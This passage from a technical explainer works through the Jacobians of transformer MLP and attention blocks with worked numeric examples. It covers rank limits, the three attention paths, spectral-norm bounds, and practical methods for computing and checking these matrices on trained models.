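Both inputs have a root mean square of 1, so normalisation with a scale of one leaves them unchanged. Moving from the first input to the second turns neuron 2 off and neuron 3 on.

| | At (1, 1) | At (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Rows of the MLP's Jacobian | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1.5), (0, 0) |
| Its singular values | 2 and 1 | 2.5 and 0 |
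| Its leading input direction | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Rows of M, with normalisation | (1, −1), (−0.5, 0.5) | (1.75, 1.75), (0, 0) |
| Singular values of M | 1.58 and 0 | 2.47 and 0 |

Two neurons are active at each input. The MLP's Jacobian has rank two at the first input but rank one at the second, because the output vectors of the two neurons active there, 1 and 3, lie along the same line. The leading input direction also differs by about 37 degrees between the two inputs.

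The Jacobian at (1, 1) gives a poor estimate of the MLP's output at (1, −1). The output at (1, 1) is (2, 1), so the linear estimate at (1, −1) is (2, −1), but the true output is (0.5, 0). As the input moves from (1, 1) towards (1, −1), the estimate is exact until the second coordinate reaches zero, because a ReLU MLP is exactly linear between switches and no ReLU switches before then.

Normalisation then removes the input's own direction. At (1, 1), the MLP's Jacobian times the input gives (2, 1), which is the exact output because this MLP has no biases and ReLU is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. M times the same input gives zero. If the stream were (10, 10) instead, the MLP's Jacobian would be unchanged, but M's largest singular value would fall from 1.58 to 0.158.

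### The gated MLP

The gated MLPs of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models compute

g = W_gate n, u = W_up n

output = W_down(φ(g) ⊙ u)

By the product rule, a small change in n affects φ(g) while u stays at its current value, and affects u while φ(g) stays at its current value. The Jacobian adds the two effects:

J_MLP = W_down · [diag(u ⊙ φ′(g)) · W_gate + diag(φ(g)) · W_up]

Adila and colleagues call the first term the gate path and the second the value path. The gate path describes how a change opens or closes each gate, which matters more when u is large. The value path describes how a change passes through the gates at their current settings. If an analyst freezes the gates, as Golden does, only the value path remains.

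In a gated MLP, each neuron still contributes a rank-one matrix with a fixed write direction, but its read direction depends on the input. With swish as the activation function, a neuron with g = 2 and u = 3 has a read direction of 3.27 times its row of W_gate plus 1.76 times its row of W_up. If g falls to −1.28 while u stays at 3, the coefficients become 0 and −0.28, so only the W_up row remains, with its sign reversed. A gated neuron can therefore respond to different changes at different inputs, while in a plain MLP only the size and sign of a neuron's contribution vary.

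A gated neuron's contribution can also be larger than a plain neuron's. The slopes of ReLU, GELU and swish never exceed about 1.13, which limits how strongly a plain neuron can respond for given weights. A gated neuron's response also scales with u and φ(g), which have no such limit. Jaca and colleagues found that activations and MLP gains both rise towards the final layers, which counteracts the shrinking effect of a longer residual-stream vector.

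### What limits the rank

Each neuron adds at most one to the rank of M, so the rank cannot exceed the hidden width (the total number of neurons) minus the number of inactive neurons. If ε is negligible, normalisation also limits the rank to at most d − 1 for RMSNorm and d − 2 for LayerNorm.

Losing one or two directions hardly matters in a stream of thousands of dimensions. Everett tested this by comparing RMSNorm with a detached version whose Jacobian removes no direction, in randomly initialised networks that normalise the stream itself after each MLP. The effective rank of the whole network's Jacobian, which Everett calculates from the singular values instead of their squares, differed by at most 0.4% of d between the two.

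Inactive neurons can reduce the rank far more. With random weights, about half the ReLU neurons are inactive at any input, so the hidden width must be at least 2d for the MLP's Jacobian to reach full rank. At 2d, its smallest singular values are still close to zero. Everett applies the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, to the matrix formed by the active rows of W_in. With q active neurons per stream dimension, the singular values of this matrix, suitably scaled, lie between 1 − 1/√q and 1 + 1/√q. At the common hidden width of 4d, q is 2 and the largest singular value is about six times the smallest. At 8d, the ratio falls to three.

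Fewer than half the neurons in a trained network may be active. If only 15% of the neurons in a ReLU MLP of width 4d were active at some input, only 0.6d neurons would be active, and the MLP would not respond to small changes in at least 40% of the dimensions of its input space. GELU and swish slopes are rarely exactly zero, so these functions mostly weaken directions without removing them. For models that use them, effective rank is more informative than the number of non-zero singular values.

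Everett's prediction also assumes that the directions W_in writes to the neurons have no special alignment with those W_out reads from them. In trained GPT-2 Medium, the average alignment across all 24 MLPs was close to that of random matrices, but the 20 or so directions at each end of the spectrum were more strongly aligned. The random-matrix prediction is therefore probably least reliable for the largest singular values.

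## The Jacobian of attention

An attention head uses a token's vector in up to three ways. As a value, the vector supplies information to other tokens; as a key, it affects how much weight that information receives; and as a query, it affects how the token's own attention is divided. A small change to the vector can therefore reach the output along three paths, and the head's Jacobian is the sum of their contributions. The value path leaves the attention weights fixed, as a detached Jacobian does. The key and query paths change the weights, so their contributions depend on the derivative of softmax.

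### Differentiating softmax

For one attending token, softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights pⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …). The derivative of pⱼ with respect to its own score is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and with respect to another score sₘ it is −pⱼpₘ. As a matrix, this is

S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Multiplying S by a set of small score changes δs₁, δs₂, … gives

δpⱼ = pⱼ(δsⱼ − δs̄)

where δs̄ is the average score change, weighted by attention. A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than this average. Raising every score equally changes none of the weights, so S always has a singular value of zero.

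With two tokens, S is p₁p₂ times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its spectral norm is 2p₁p₂. The norm is 0.5 at weights of (0.5, 0.5) and about 0.02 at (0.99, 0.01), so the same small change in scores moves the weights about a twenty-fifth as much in the second case.

With more tokens, the sorted weights give a good idea of the singular values. The k-th singular value of S lies between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest weights, and Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, lower the upper limit to

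p₍ₖ₎(1 − p₍ₖ₎ + p₍ₖ₊₁₎)

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest weight. For weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, this limits the largest singular value to 0.375, which is its exact value. It follows that the spectral norm of S never exceeds 0.5, however many tokens there are. If T tokens share the attention equally, the norm is 1/T.

### Three paths through one head

Write nⱼ for the normalised stream of token j and d_h for the head dimension, the size of the head's queries, keys and values. The head computes

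qᵢ = W_Q nᵢ, kⱼ = W_K nⱼ, vⱼ = W_V nⱼ

sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀkⱼ/√d_h

output for token i = W_O v̄ᵢ, where v̄ᵢ = pᵢ₁v₁ + … + pᵢᵢvᵢ

If nⱼ changes by a small δ, vⱼ changes by W_V δ along the value path, and the head multiplies that change by the attention weight pᵢⱼ.

Along the key path, one of token i's scores, sᵢⱼ, changes by qᵢᵀW_K δ/√d_h. If the score rises, token j gains weight and the other tokens lose it, so the average value moves from v̄ᵢ towards vⱼ. By the rule for δpⱼ, it moves by pᵢⱼ(vⱼ − v̄ᵢ) times the change in the score.

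The query path exists only when j = i. A change in the query alters all of token i's scores, the m-th by kₘᵀW_Q δ/√d_h. Each score change shifts the weighted average of the values, and these shifts add up.

| Path | Derivative of the head's output for token i with respect to nⱼ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Value | pᵢⱼ W_O W_V | every j ≤ i |
| Key | pᵢⱼ W_O (vⱼ − v̄ᵢ) qᵢᵀ W_K/√d_h | every j ≤ i |
| Query | W_O [Σₘ pᵢₘ (vₘ − v̄ᵢ) kₘᵀ] W_Q/√d_h | j = i only |

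*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) gives these three terms in more compact notation, for attention with and without a causal mask. The only change with the mask is that the sums stop at token i. Yudin and colleagues credit *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) with the first closed formula for a head's Jacobian.

The key path has rank at most one, because it depends only on the change in a single score. The value path can have a much higher rank, but its size is proportional to the attention weight. The weights sum to one, so the average size of the value term over T input tokens is 1/T of its size at a weight of one (*Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, 2026). In a long text, most of a head's cross-token Jacobians therefore have a small value path.

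Llama and many other current models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. These rotations don't depend on the activations, so they add no fourth path to the Jacobian and only multiply W_Q and W_K by fixed matrices.

### A head with two tokens

In this example, the stream has two numbers and the head has dimension one, so each query, key and value is a single number. The streams are x₁ = (1, 1) and x₂ = (1, −1), the two inputs from the three-neuron example. RMSNorm with a scale of one leaves them unchanged. The head has W_Q = (0.693, 0), W_K = (0, 1) and W_V = (2, 1), and it writes along (1, 0).

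Token 2 has a query of 0.693. The keys are 1 and −1, so its scores are 0.693 and −0.693, which give weights of 0.8 for token 1 and 0.2 for itself. The values are 3 and 1. Their weighted average is 2.6, and the head's output for token 2 is (2.6, 0).

The second row of every Jacobian here is zero because the head writes nothing to the second coordinate. The table gives the first rows for token 2's output.

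| Path | With respect to n₁ | With respect to n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.8 × (2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8) | 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2) |
| Key | 0.8 × (3 − 2.6) × 0.693 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.22) | 0.2 × (1 − 2.6) × 0.693 × (0, 1) = (0, −0.22) |
| Query | none | (0.8 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1.6) × (−1)) × (0.693, 0) = (0.44, 0) |
| Sum | (1.6, 1.02) | (0.84, −0.02) |

The cross-token matrix, before normalisation, has rows (1.6, 1.02) and (0, 0). We can check this by raising the second number of n₁ by 0.1, which increases the head's output from 2.6 to 2.703. The full matrix predicts an increase of 0.102, while the value path alone predicts 0.08.

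The paths can also offset each other. For a change in the second number of n₂, the value path contributes 0.2 and the key path −0.22, so the head's output hardly changes. For a change in the first number, the query path contributes slightly more than the value path.

To get derivatives with respect to the streams, we multiply each matrix on the right by the normalisation's Jacobian at the input token. At x₁ this Jacobian has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so the first row of the cross-token matrix becomes (0.29, −0.29). At x₂ all its entries are 0.5, so the first row of the same-token matrix becomes (0.41, 0.41). Each resulting matrix maps its input token's stream to zero, as it must for any pre-normalised sublayer.

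### The query path depends on how the attended tokens differ

Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, write the query path in a form that shows what limits it:

W_O W_V Cᵢ W_Kᵀ W_Q/√d_h

Here Cᵢ is the attention-weighted covariance of the attended tokens:

Cᵢ = Σₘ pᵢₘ (nₘ − n̄ᵢ)(nₘ − n̄ᵢ)ᵀ

where n̄ᵢ is their weighted average. Reading from the right, W_Q and W_K determine how a change in the query alters the scores, Cᵢ determines how the new weights shift the average token, and W_V and W_O carry that shift to the output. With rotated keys, the covariance between the values and the rotated keys takes the place of W_V Cᵢ W_Kᵀ.

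Cᵢ is zero if all the attended tokens are identical, because moving weight between them leaves the average unchanged. It is also zero when one token has all the weight, since the average is then that token. Castin and colleagues show that if all the tokens lie within a distance R of some point, the spectral norm of Cᵢ is at most R². The norm reaches this limit when attention is split equally between two tokens at distance R on opposite sides of the point. The two tokens in the example are 2 apart, so R is 1. The norm is 0.64 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and would be 1 at equal weights.

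The covariance also shows why a small softmax Jacobian doesn't always mean a weak query path. Suppose each token in the example were replaced by 500 identical copies that shared its weight. The spectral norm of S would fall from 0.32 to 0.0016, but the covariance and the query path would stay the same, because the smaller changes in individual weights would add up over many more tokens. Yudin and colleagues argue that gradients for the query and key weights shrink both when attention is nearly uniform and when it is concentrated. Their argument rests on an upper bound that contains the norm of S multiplied by a power of the token matrix's norm, and the token matrix's norm can grow with the length of the text. Uniform attention over tokens that differ can therefore still leave a substantial query path.

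Concentrated attention, often called saturation, removes the query and key paths. The token with all the weight has vⱼ = v̄ᵢ, and every other token has zero weight, so the key term is zero for every token. *Echo* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the derivative with respect to the query. Castin and colleagues reach the same limit by multiplying every token by a growing factor R. The key and query terms contain a factor of R², but if each token has a single highest score, the weights approach zero and one exponentially fast, so only the value path remains. They consider this limit oversimplified for trained models, where tokens typically give noticeable weight to several others.

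Larger query or key weights can cause saturation, but they also multiply the terms that saturation shrinks. In the example, making W_Q 3.3 times as large moves the attention weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.99, 0.01). The norm of S falls by a factor of 16, but the query path falls only from 0.44 to 0.09. Even when the query path is near zero, a larger change in the query could still move the attention weight to another token, because the Jacobian describes only the first-order response.

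Do and Thai show that the query path's rank is at most the number of dimensions in which the attended tokens differ from their average. For the fifth token, that number is at most four, regardless of the residual stream's width. At one operating point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, the measured rank equaled this limit, and input changes outside the predicted directions produced almost no response through the query path.

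They also tested how wrong predictions based on the value path alone can be. In each of GPT-2 Medium, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, they found changes that would shrink if the attention weights stayed fixed but grow when the weights can respond. At the GPT-2 operating point, every change within a 47-dimensional subspace behaved this way. In the four models, the query path alone was most often enough to cause the reversal, though some changes needed both the query and key paths. The comparison between models used two prompts per model and randomly chosen 64-dimensional subspaces, so it shows that such changes exist in several architectures but doesn't establish how common they are.

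### Adding the heads

The heads' outputs add up, and so do their Jacobians. The attention sublayer's Jacobian for tokens i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = [sum over heads of the value, key and query terms] · J_norm(xⱼ)

with the query terms present only when i = j. J_norm(xⱼ) is the normalisation's Jacobian, which all the heads share.

One head's matrix has rank at most d_h, because all three of its paths pass through the d_h numbers that W_O takes as input. In Llama 3.1 8B, d_h is 128 and the stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the rank is at most about 3% of the stream's dimension. The sum over heads can have a higher rank because each head has its own W_O and can write to different directions. In the example, a second head that wrote along (0, 1) would fill the empty second row, and the combined matrix could have rank two before normalisation.

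In Llama 3.1 8B, a cross-token attention Jacobian has rank at most 1,056, about a quarter of d, because the 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values. The value paths of four heads that share W_V all respond to the same 128 input directions, so the value paths of all 32 heads have a combined rank of at most 8 × 128 = 1,024. The key paths add at most one per head. Without this sharing, the number of heads would allow full rank, since 32 × 128 = 4,096 = d. The 1,056 limit doesn't apply to the same-token Jacobian, because every head has its own W_Q.

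The heads' contributions could reinforce one another or cancel out. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measured this in Qwen2.5 0.5B, TinyLlama 1.1B, OPT 1.3B and Pythia 410M. It compared the Frobenius norm of the summed matrix with the norm it would have if the heads' matrices were perpendicular, meaning that the products of corresponding entries in any two of them sum to zero. For the value path alone, the actual norm was 3% to 17% lower. With the key and query paths included, the difference ranged from less than 1% to 14%. Pythia had no measurable difference before training, so training seems to introduce modest cancellation.

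Because the heads are nearly perpendicular, the norm of their sum is much smaller than the sum of their separate norms. For the value and key paths together, Maiorca and colleagues found that the spectral norm of the summed matrix was between 22% and 49% of the sum of the heads' separate spectral norms. Published bounds for several heads usually add the separate norms, so they can be two to five times too high for this reason alone.

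### Bounds on the spectral norm

An upper bound on the Jacobian's spectral norm limits how much attention's output can change relative to a small change in its input, and finding one doesn't require computing the Jacobian. Kim and colleagues proved that no finite bound holds for all inputs to standard attention, because the Jacobian's key and query terms contain products of token vectors and can grow with the square of the vectors' length. Normalisation limits this length, so bounds that assume token vectors of limited length are useful in practice.

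For one head with a causal mask and T tokens of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the spectral norm of the full-sequence Jacobian is at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖B‖²R⁴(T + 1) + T)

where B = W_QᵀW_K/√d_h and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. This bound treats the normalised tokens as the input and leaves out W_O, which multiplies it by at most ‖W_O‖.

The bound grows with the square root of T. The value path shows how this can happen. If all T tokens put their full weight on the first one, a change in that token appears in T outputs, and the combined change is √T times as long as the change in any one of them. Jaca and colleagues measured roughly this growth in a small reasoning model. In BERT, Castin and colleagues found slower growth, close to the fourth root of T, on texts of up to 100 tokens, but inputs they constructed to be sensitive reached the square-root rate. In trained GPT-2,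 the norm could grow faster than √T, apparently because the length of the normalised tokens also changed with the length of the text, so R was not constant.

The bound by Castin and colleagues is the same whether attention is saturated or evenly split. Yudin and colleagues instead use the attention weights at the operating point. Let P be the matrix of attention weights, N the matrix whose rows are the normalised tokens, and Sᵢ the softmax Jacobian for token i. Their bound is

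‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖N‖²‖B‖ · maxᵢ‖Sᵢ‖)

The term with ‖P‖ covers the value path. The other term covers the key and query paths, which each contribute one of the two copies. This term disappears if every token's attention is saturated. The derivation also works with a causal mask, because masked tokens have a weight of zero.

For the two-token head in the example, with the Jacobian taken with respect to both normalised tokens, the values are:

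| | Spectral norm |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 2.98 |
| Bound by Yudin and colleagues | 4.86 |
| Bound by Castin and colleagues | 10.79 |

Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on 5,000 ImageNet pictures using ViT-L, an image transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. Across the model's heads and layers, their bound was tighter than the one by Castin and colleagues and another earlier bound. Their estimate of the softmax factor ‖Sᵢ‖ had an average relative error of 3.5%, compared with 85% for an earlier estimate based only on the largest weight, 2p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎). The largest weight itself, used as an estimate, was on average about 21 times the true norm, because it approaches one when the softmax saturates while the true norm approaches zero.

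The bound as a whole can be less accurate than its softmax factor. It multiplies the norms of separate matrices, as if the directions that each one stretches most always lined up. It also uses the largest softmax factor in the sequence, so one token with evenly split attention can raise the bound even if every other token is saturated. The softmax factor often keeps the bound low in practice, but ‖N‖² can grow in proportion to T, faster than the √T growth in the bound by Castin and colleagues.

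Yudin and colleagues also tested whether changing the attention weights affects a trained network's sensitivity. They fine-tuned ViT-B, a smaller image transformer, with a penalty on the softmax factor. On CIFAR-100 images, the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian, measured from just after the patch-embedding layer, fell considerably. In one version, accuracy under a strong adversarial attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

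## Computing the matrix on a trained model and checking it

Analysts usually compute a block's Jacobian with automatic differentiation, in a library such as PyTorch or JAX, rather than by multiplying out the formulas for normalisation, the MLP and attention by hand. The library records the operations that a function performs and applies the chain rule to each. The result is exact apart from rounding. The usual mistakes are differentiating a slightly different function from the one the model computes, or evaluating the derivative at the wrong input.

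### From a forward pass to a matrix

An analyst first runs the model on a text and stores each token's residual stream as it enters and leaves the block. In PyTorch, a hook (a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model does) can store both during an ordinary forward pass. The stored streams provide the real context for a function that takes one token's stream as its input:

```
X = streams entering the block     # n × d, model in evaluation mode
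Y = streams leaving the block      # n × d, same forward pass

function f(x):                     # x replaces token j's stream
    Z = copy of X with row j set to x
    return block(Z, positions, causal mask)[i]

check that f(X[j]) matches Y[i]
J = jacobian(f, at X[j])           # d × d
R = J − I if i = j, otherwise J
save singular values, leading directions, norms and settings
discard J and R
```

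Setting i = j gives the same-token Jacobian, and setting j < i gives a cross-token Jacobian. Evaluation mode turns off dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training.

The comparison with Y helps catch indexing errors. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a published collection of multi-layer Jacobians, describes four wrong attempts caused by indexing conventions, one of which was that "layer ℓ" meant the stream leaving block ℓ. All four attempts gave plausible numbers, and the author found the errors only by comparing the results with a published lens.

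Running the whole block on every token is simple but does unnecessary work. Changing token i's stream cannot alter the keys and values of earlier tokens in the same block, so an analyst can compute those once, reuse them, and run only token i through the MLP. Unlike processing the token in isolation, this leaves the derivative unchanged. It also uses much less memory. Llama 3.1 8B's MLP has 14,336 hidden units, so computing all 4,096 rows of the Jacobian at once takes 235 MB for the gradients at that layer if one token passes through it, and 235 GB if 1,000 do.

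### Single products and full matrices

Automatic differentiation works in two directions. Forward mode takes an input change v and returns Jv, a Jacobian-vector product. Reverse mode takes an output direction u and returns uᵀJ, a vector-Jacobian product. Neither has to build J, and each takes about as much compute as one or two forward passes through the block. For the toy matrix, forward mode with v = (0.08, 0.06) returns the predicted output change, (0.12, 0.16), and reverse mode with u = (1, 0) returns the first row, (1.2, 0.4).

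A full Jacobian takes d reverse-mode passes, one per row. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) gives the same count for the Jacobian lens, one backward pass per dimension for each prompt.

Many questions need only one product of the Jacobian with a vector. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) picks a direction in a model's output, computes its derivatives with respect to every input token in a single backward pass, and measures each token's influence by the length of its derivative. Similarly, one backward pass through a block, starting from one output coordinate of token i, gives one row of Jᵢⱼ for every j. One forward-mode product gives the response of all later tokens to a single input change.

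For the MLP, the closed formula takes less computation than automatic differentiation. In Llama 3.1 8B, it needs one large matrix multiplication and a third of the arithmetic. It also provides an independent check on the automatic result.

### The largest singular values

Power iteration finds the spectral norm without building the matrix. It starts with a random direction v, computes Jv in forward mode, multiplies the result by Jᵀ in reverse mode, rescales it to length one and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along input direction vₖ by σₖ², so v gradually aligns with the direction that has the largest gain. For the toy matrix, whose gains are 2 and 0.5, starting from (1, 0) gives an initial estimate of 1.63 for the largest gain. The estimate is 1.998 after one round and 2.000 after two.

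Convergence is much slower when the leading gains are close together. Suppose they are 2 and 1.9, and the starting direction contains equal amounts of both. If the iteration stops once the estimated gain changes by less than 0.1%, it ends after eleven rounds. The estimated gain is then 1.991, but the estimated direction is still 18 degrees from the true one. The skip connection makes close gains more common, because all of J's gains are close to 1 when R is small.

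*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) uses power iteration on small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by updating a state of 99,328 numbers. The full Jacobian of one update would take up 39 GB. The study ran ten rounds with a tolerance of 0.1%, then checked that the length of Jᵀu₁ was close to σ₁. The two agreed to within 1.3% over 1,100 measurements. This supports the estimated gains but only weakly tests the directions. In the example with gains of 2 and 1.9, the length of Jᵀu₁ is within 0.05% of σ₁, but the vectors Jᵀu₁ and σ₁v₁ differ by 3%, so comparing the vectors is a stricter test. Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds for the attention Jacobian of a full sequence.

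Two other methods find several singular values at once. Lanczos iteration keeps the vectors that power iteration discards and computes the best combination of them, so it usually needs fewer products. A randomised decomposition multiplies J by a batch of random directions, perhaps 80 to find the top 64 singular values. It turns the outputs into perpendicular vectors, multiplies each by Jᵀ, and decomposes the resulting 80 × 4,096 matrix. This works best if the singular values fall off steeply. If they don't, further multiplications by J and Jᵀ improve the accuracy.

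Golden used Lanczos iteration on detached Jacobians of the whole Gemma 3 4B model to find the top 16 singular vectors for texts of up to 100 tokens. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the method handled just over 400 tokens when computing only the top singular vector for each token.

### Estimating the overall size

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing it by d gives the average squared gain for a change in a random direction, which Jaca and colleagues use to measure expansion. For the toy matrix, this average is (4 + 0.25)/2, or about 2.1.

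Averaging ‖Jg‖² over a few random vectors g estimates the squared Frobenius norm of J with little compute. If the entries of g are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of ‖Jg‖² is the squared Frobenius norm. With m vectors, the relative standard error of the average is at most √(2/(ms)), where s is the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. With 16 vectors, the error is at most 5% if the stable rank is 50, but it can reach 35% if the stable rank is 1. When the stable rank is 1, a single singular value accounts for the whole norm, so power iteration is the better method.

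Analysts can reuse the same probes when comparing models or layers of the same width. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* uses the same 32 random directions at every training checkpoint, so differences between checkpoints can't come from the choice of probes.

| Method | Products needed | Sufficient for |
|---|---|---|
| One forward-mode product | 1 | The response to one chosen change |
| One reverse-mode product | 1 | What influences one chosen output direction |
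| Random probes | About 10 to 100 | The Frobenius norm |
| Power iteration | 2 per round | The spectral norm and, with probes, the stable rank |
| Lanczos or randomised decomposition | A few times the number of directions wanted | The leading gains and directions |
| Full automatic differentiation | d | Effective rank, all eigenvalues, the smallest gains and the mean Jacobian |

### Memory and time

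At d = 4,096, one Jacobian in float32 (four bytes per number) takes 67 MB. The same-token Jacobians of 32 layers take 2.1 GB per token, or 2.1 TB for 1,000 tokens. The full grid for a single block and a text of 1,000 tokens would take 34 TB.

Summaries take far less space than the full matrices. All the singular values of those 32,000 same-token matrices fit in about 0.5 GB, and saving the 64 leading input and output directions of each matrix adds 67 GB. A mean Jacobian requires only a running sum for each layer. Fernando and Guitchounts kept this sum in float64 (eight bytes per number) to limit accumulated rounding error.

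Computing the full Jacobian of one block is manageable. A block in Llama 3.1 8B has about 218 million weights, and a backward pass for one token performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A full Jacobian needs 4,096 passes, or about 1.8 trillion operations. On a GPU that sustained 20 trillion float32 operations a second, one matrix would take 0.09 seconds, and 32,000 matrices would take about 48 minutes. Computing every singular value and vector adds a similar number of operations, which GPUs usually perform less efficiently.

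Fifty rounds of power iteration need only 100 products, but the rounds must run one after another. A GPU can compute many rows of a full Jacobian in parallel, so power iteration reduces the time by less than it reduces the number of products.

Golden's published timings are for whole models, from the input embeddings to the final output vector, so they don't show how long a single block takes. Computing the detached Jacobians for an eight-token text took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B in float32 on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in float64 on a GPU with 40 GB. The 14B model's weights would take over 110 GB in float64, so they can't all have been in the GPU's memory at once, which makes the second timing hard to compare with others.

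### Checking the numbers

A faulty Jacobian often looks reasonable, so it is worth running several checks on a few tokens and layers before a large computation.

| Check | Expected result | Likely causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the rebuilt block's output with the stored output | Equal up to rounding | Wrong layer, position, mask or context |
| Compare Jv with finite differences | Agreement over a range of step sizes | Part of the calculation is frozen, or J is transposed |
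| Differentiate with respect to a later token | Exactly zero | Missing causal mask or swapped token indices |
| Multiply a pre-normalised sublayer's Jacobian by its own input | Almost zero | Normalisation is missing or frozen, or the input comes from the wrong point in the block |
| Set the output weights and biases of attention and the MLP to zero | J equals the identity matrix | Skip connection missing or counted twice |
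| Repeat in higher precision | The same leading singular values | Rounding errors |

Detaching a value can change the derivatives without changing the output, so matching outputs do not guarantee matching derivatives. The Sudoku networks in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* normally run with code that stops gradients in places. The study removed that code before differentiating, then confirmed that the float32 outputs were identical to the original ones. If an analyst overlooked such code in a language model, the output check would still pass, but a comparison with finite differences would reveal the error.

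A central finite difference estimates Jv without any automatic differentiation:

Jv ≈ (F(x + hv) − F(x − hv)) / 2h

The step size h can't be too large or too small. The error from curvature grows with h², while rounding error grows as h shrinks, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If an output lies between 1 and 2, float32 rounding can cause an error of 0.06 in the derivative at h = 10⁻⁶, but only 0.00006 at h = 10⁻³. A correct Jacobian therefore agrees best with finite differences at intermediate step sizes. If the disagreement stays the same across those sizes, the Jacobian is probably wrong.

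*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* ran this check in float64, because the residual streams in GPT-2's late layers are so large that float32 preserved too little of the signal. The largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. *JLence*, another reimplementation of the lens, reports agreement to about 1–2%. A check with that much error would catch a missing skip connection but might miss a small frozen term. Trying several step sizes would show whether rounding or curvature could explain the error.

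The check that multiplies a sublayer's Jacobian by the sublayer's own input does not apply to a whole block. For the MLP, that input is the stream after attention. The product should be close to zero, but if the stream's norm is very small, normalisation's constant ε can make it clearly non-zero. With a root mean square of 0.01 and an ε of 10⁻⁵, the product is about 9% of a bias-free sublayer's output. A moderately non-zero product in the first block may therefore be correct.

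### Precision and attention kernels

Many models run in 16-bit formats, which are too coarse for most of these calculations. The usual fix is to convert the block to float32 before differentiating, as Fernando and Guitchounts did. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* also turned off TF32, a faster mode in which some GPUs round the inputs of float32 matrix multiplications to about three significant digits. A program can use TF32 even when all its stored numbers are float32.

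Float32 is normally precise enough for the largest singular values but not always for the smallest. Thousands of additions can plausibly produce rounding errors of around a millionth of the largest singular value. Fernando and Guitchounts report that in early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest. A ratio that high should be confirmed in float64, because the smallest singular values could be mostly rounding error. Ostrow and colleagues analysed only the top 100 singular values of their multi-layer float32 Jacobians because the rest might be noisy.

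Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention compute the scores, softmax and weighted sum in a single GPU routine, without storing the full matrix of attention weights. They support the backward pass needed for training, but many lack forward-mode or second derivatives, so a Jacobian-vector product may fail with an error. Some also accept only 16-bit inputs, which rules out a float32 or float64 check.

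The solution is to use an ordinary attention implementation, built from separate matrix multiplications and a softmax. In PyTorch this is the "math" backend, and in Hugging Face's Transformers library it is "eager" attention. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* set the backend explicitly, since PyTorch may otherwise choose different kernels on different hardware. The ordinary implementation uses more memory on long texts, but a same-token Jacobian needs only one row of attention weights per head.

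### How far the approximation holds

A correct Jacobian may still be accurate only for very small changes. To measure its range, an analyst adds changes Δ of increasing size to the stream, runs the block again and computes the relative error:

error = ‖F(x + Δ) − F(x) − JΔ‖ / ‖F(x + Δ) − F(x)‖

For the toy block at a = b = 1, the errors are:

| Length of the change | Along the direction with gain 2 | Along the direction with gain 0.5 |
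|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 5.1% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 41.6% |

The relative error stays near or below 5% for changes of length up to 0.3 along the stronger direction, but only up to about 0.1 along the weaker one. The block curves less along the weaker direction, but the relative error is larger because the response is only a quarter as strong. In a trained block, it therefore makes sense to test the leading input directions, random directions and the changes that the analysis is meant to explain.

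Another test is whether the effects of two changes add up. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) changed the stream at a chosen layer and token by varying amounts and measured a single output number. It compared the responses with a straight line. It also compared the response to two changes made together with the sum of the responses to each change alone. Both errors stayed mostly below 20% over the range tested. Very small changes sometimes gave misleadingly large errors because the calculation divides by a response close to zero.

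Jaca and colleagues changed one token's embedding and found that the size of the resulting change in later layers was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original change, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. This is consistent with a linear response, but it doesn't show whether a Jacobian predicts the direction of the resulting change. The proportionality did not hold for very small changes because 16-bit rounding set a minimum on the measured difference.

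*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check on individual language-model layers. It uses the relative error above with Δ = αa, where a is the vector that the preceding layer added to the token's stream. Setting α = 0.1 increases that contribution by 10%, and α = −1 removes it. If the contribution is a tenth as long as the stream, α = 0.1 changes the stream by only 1% of its length.

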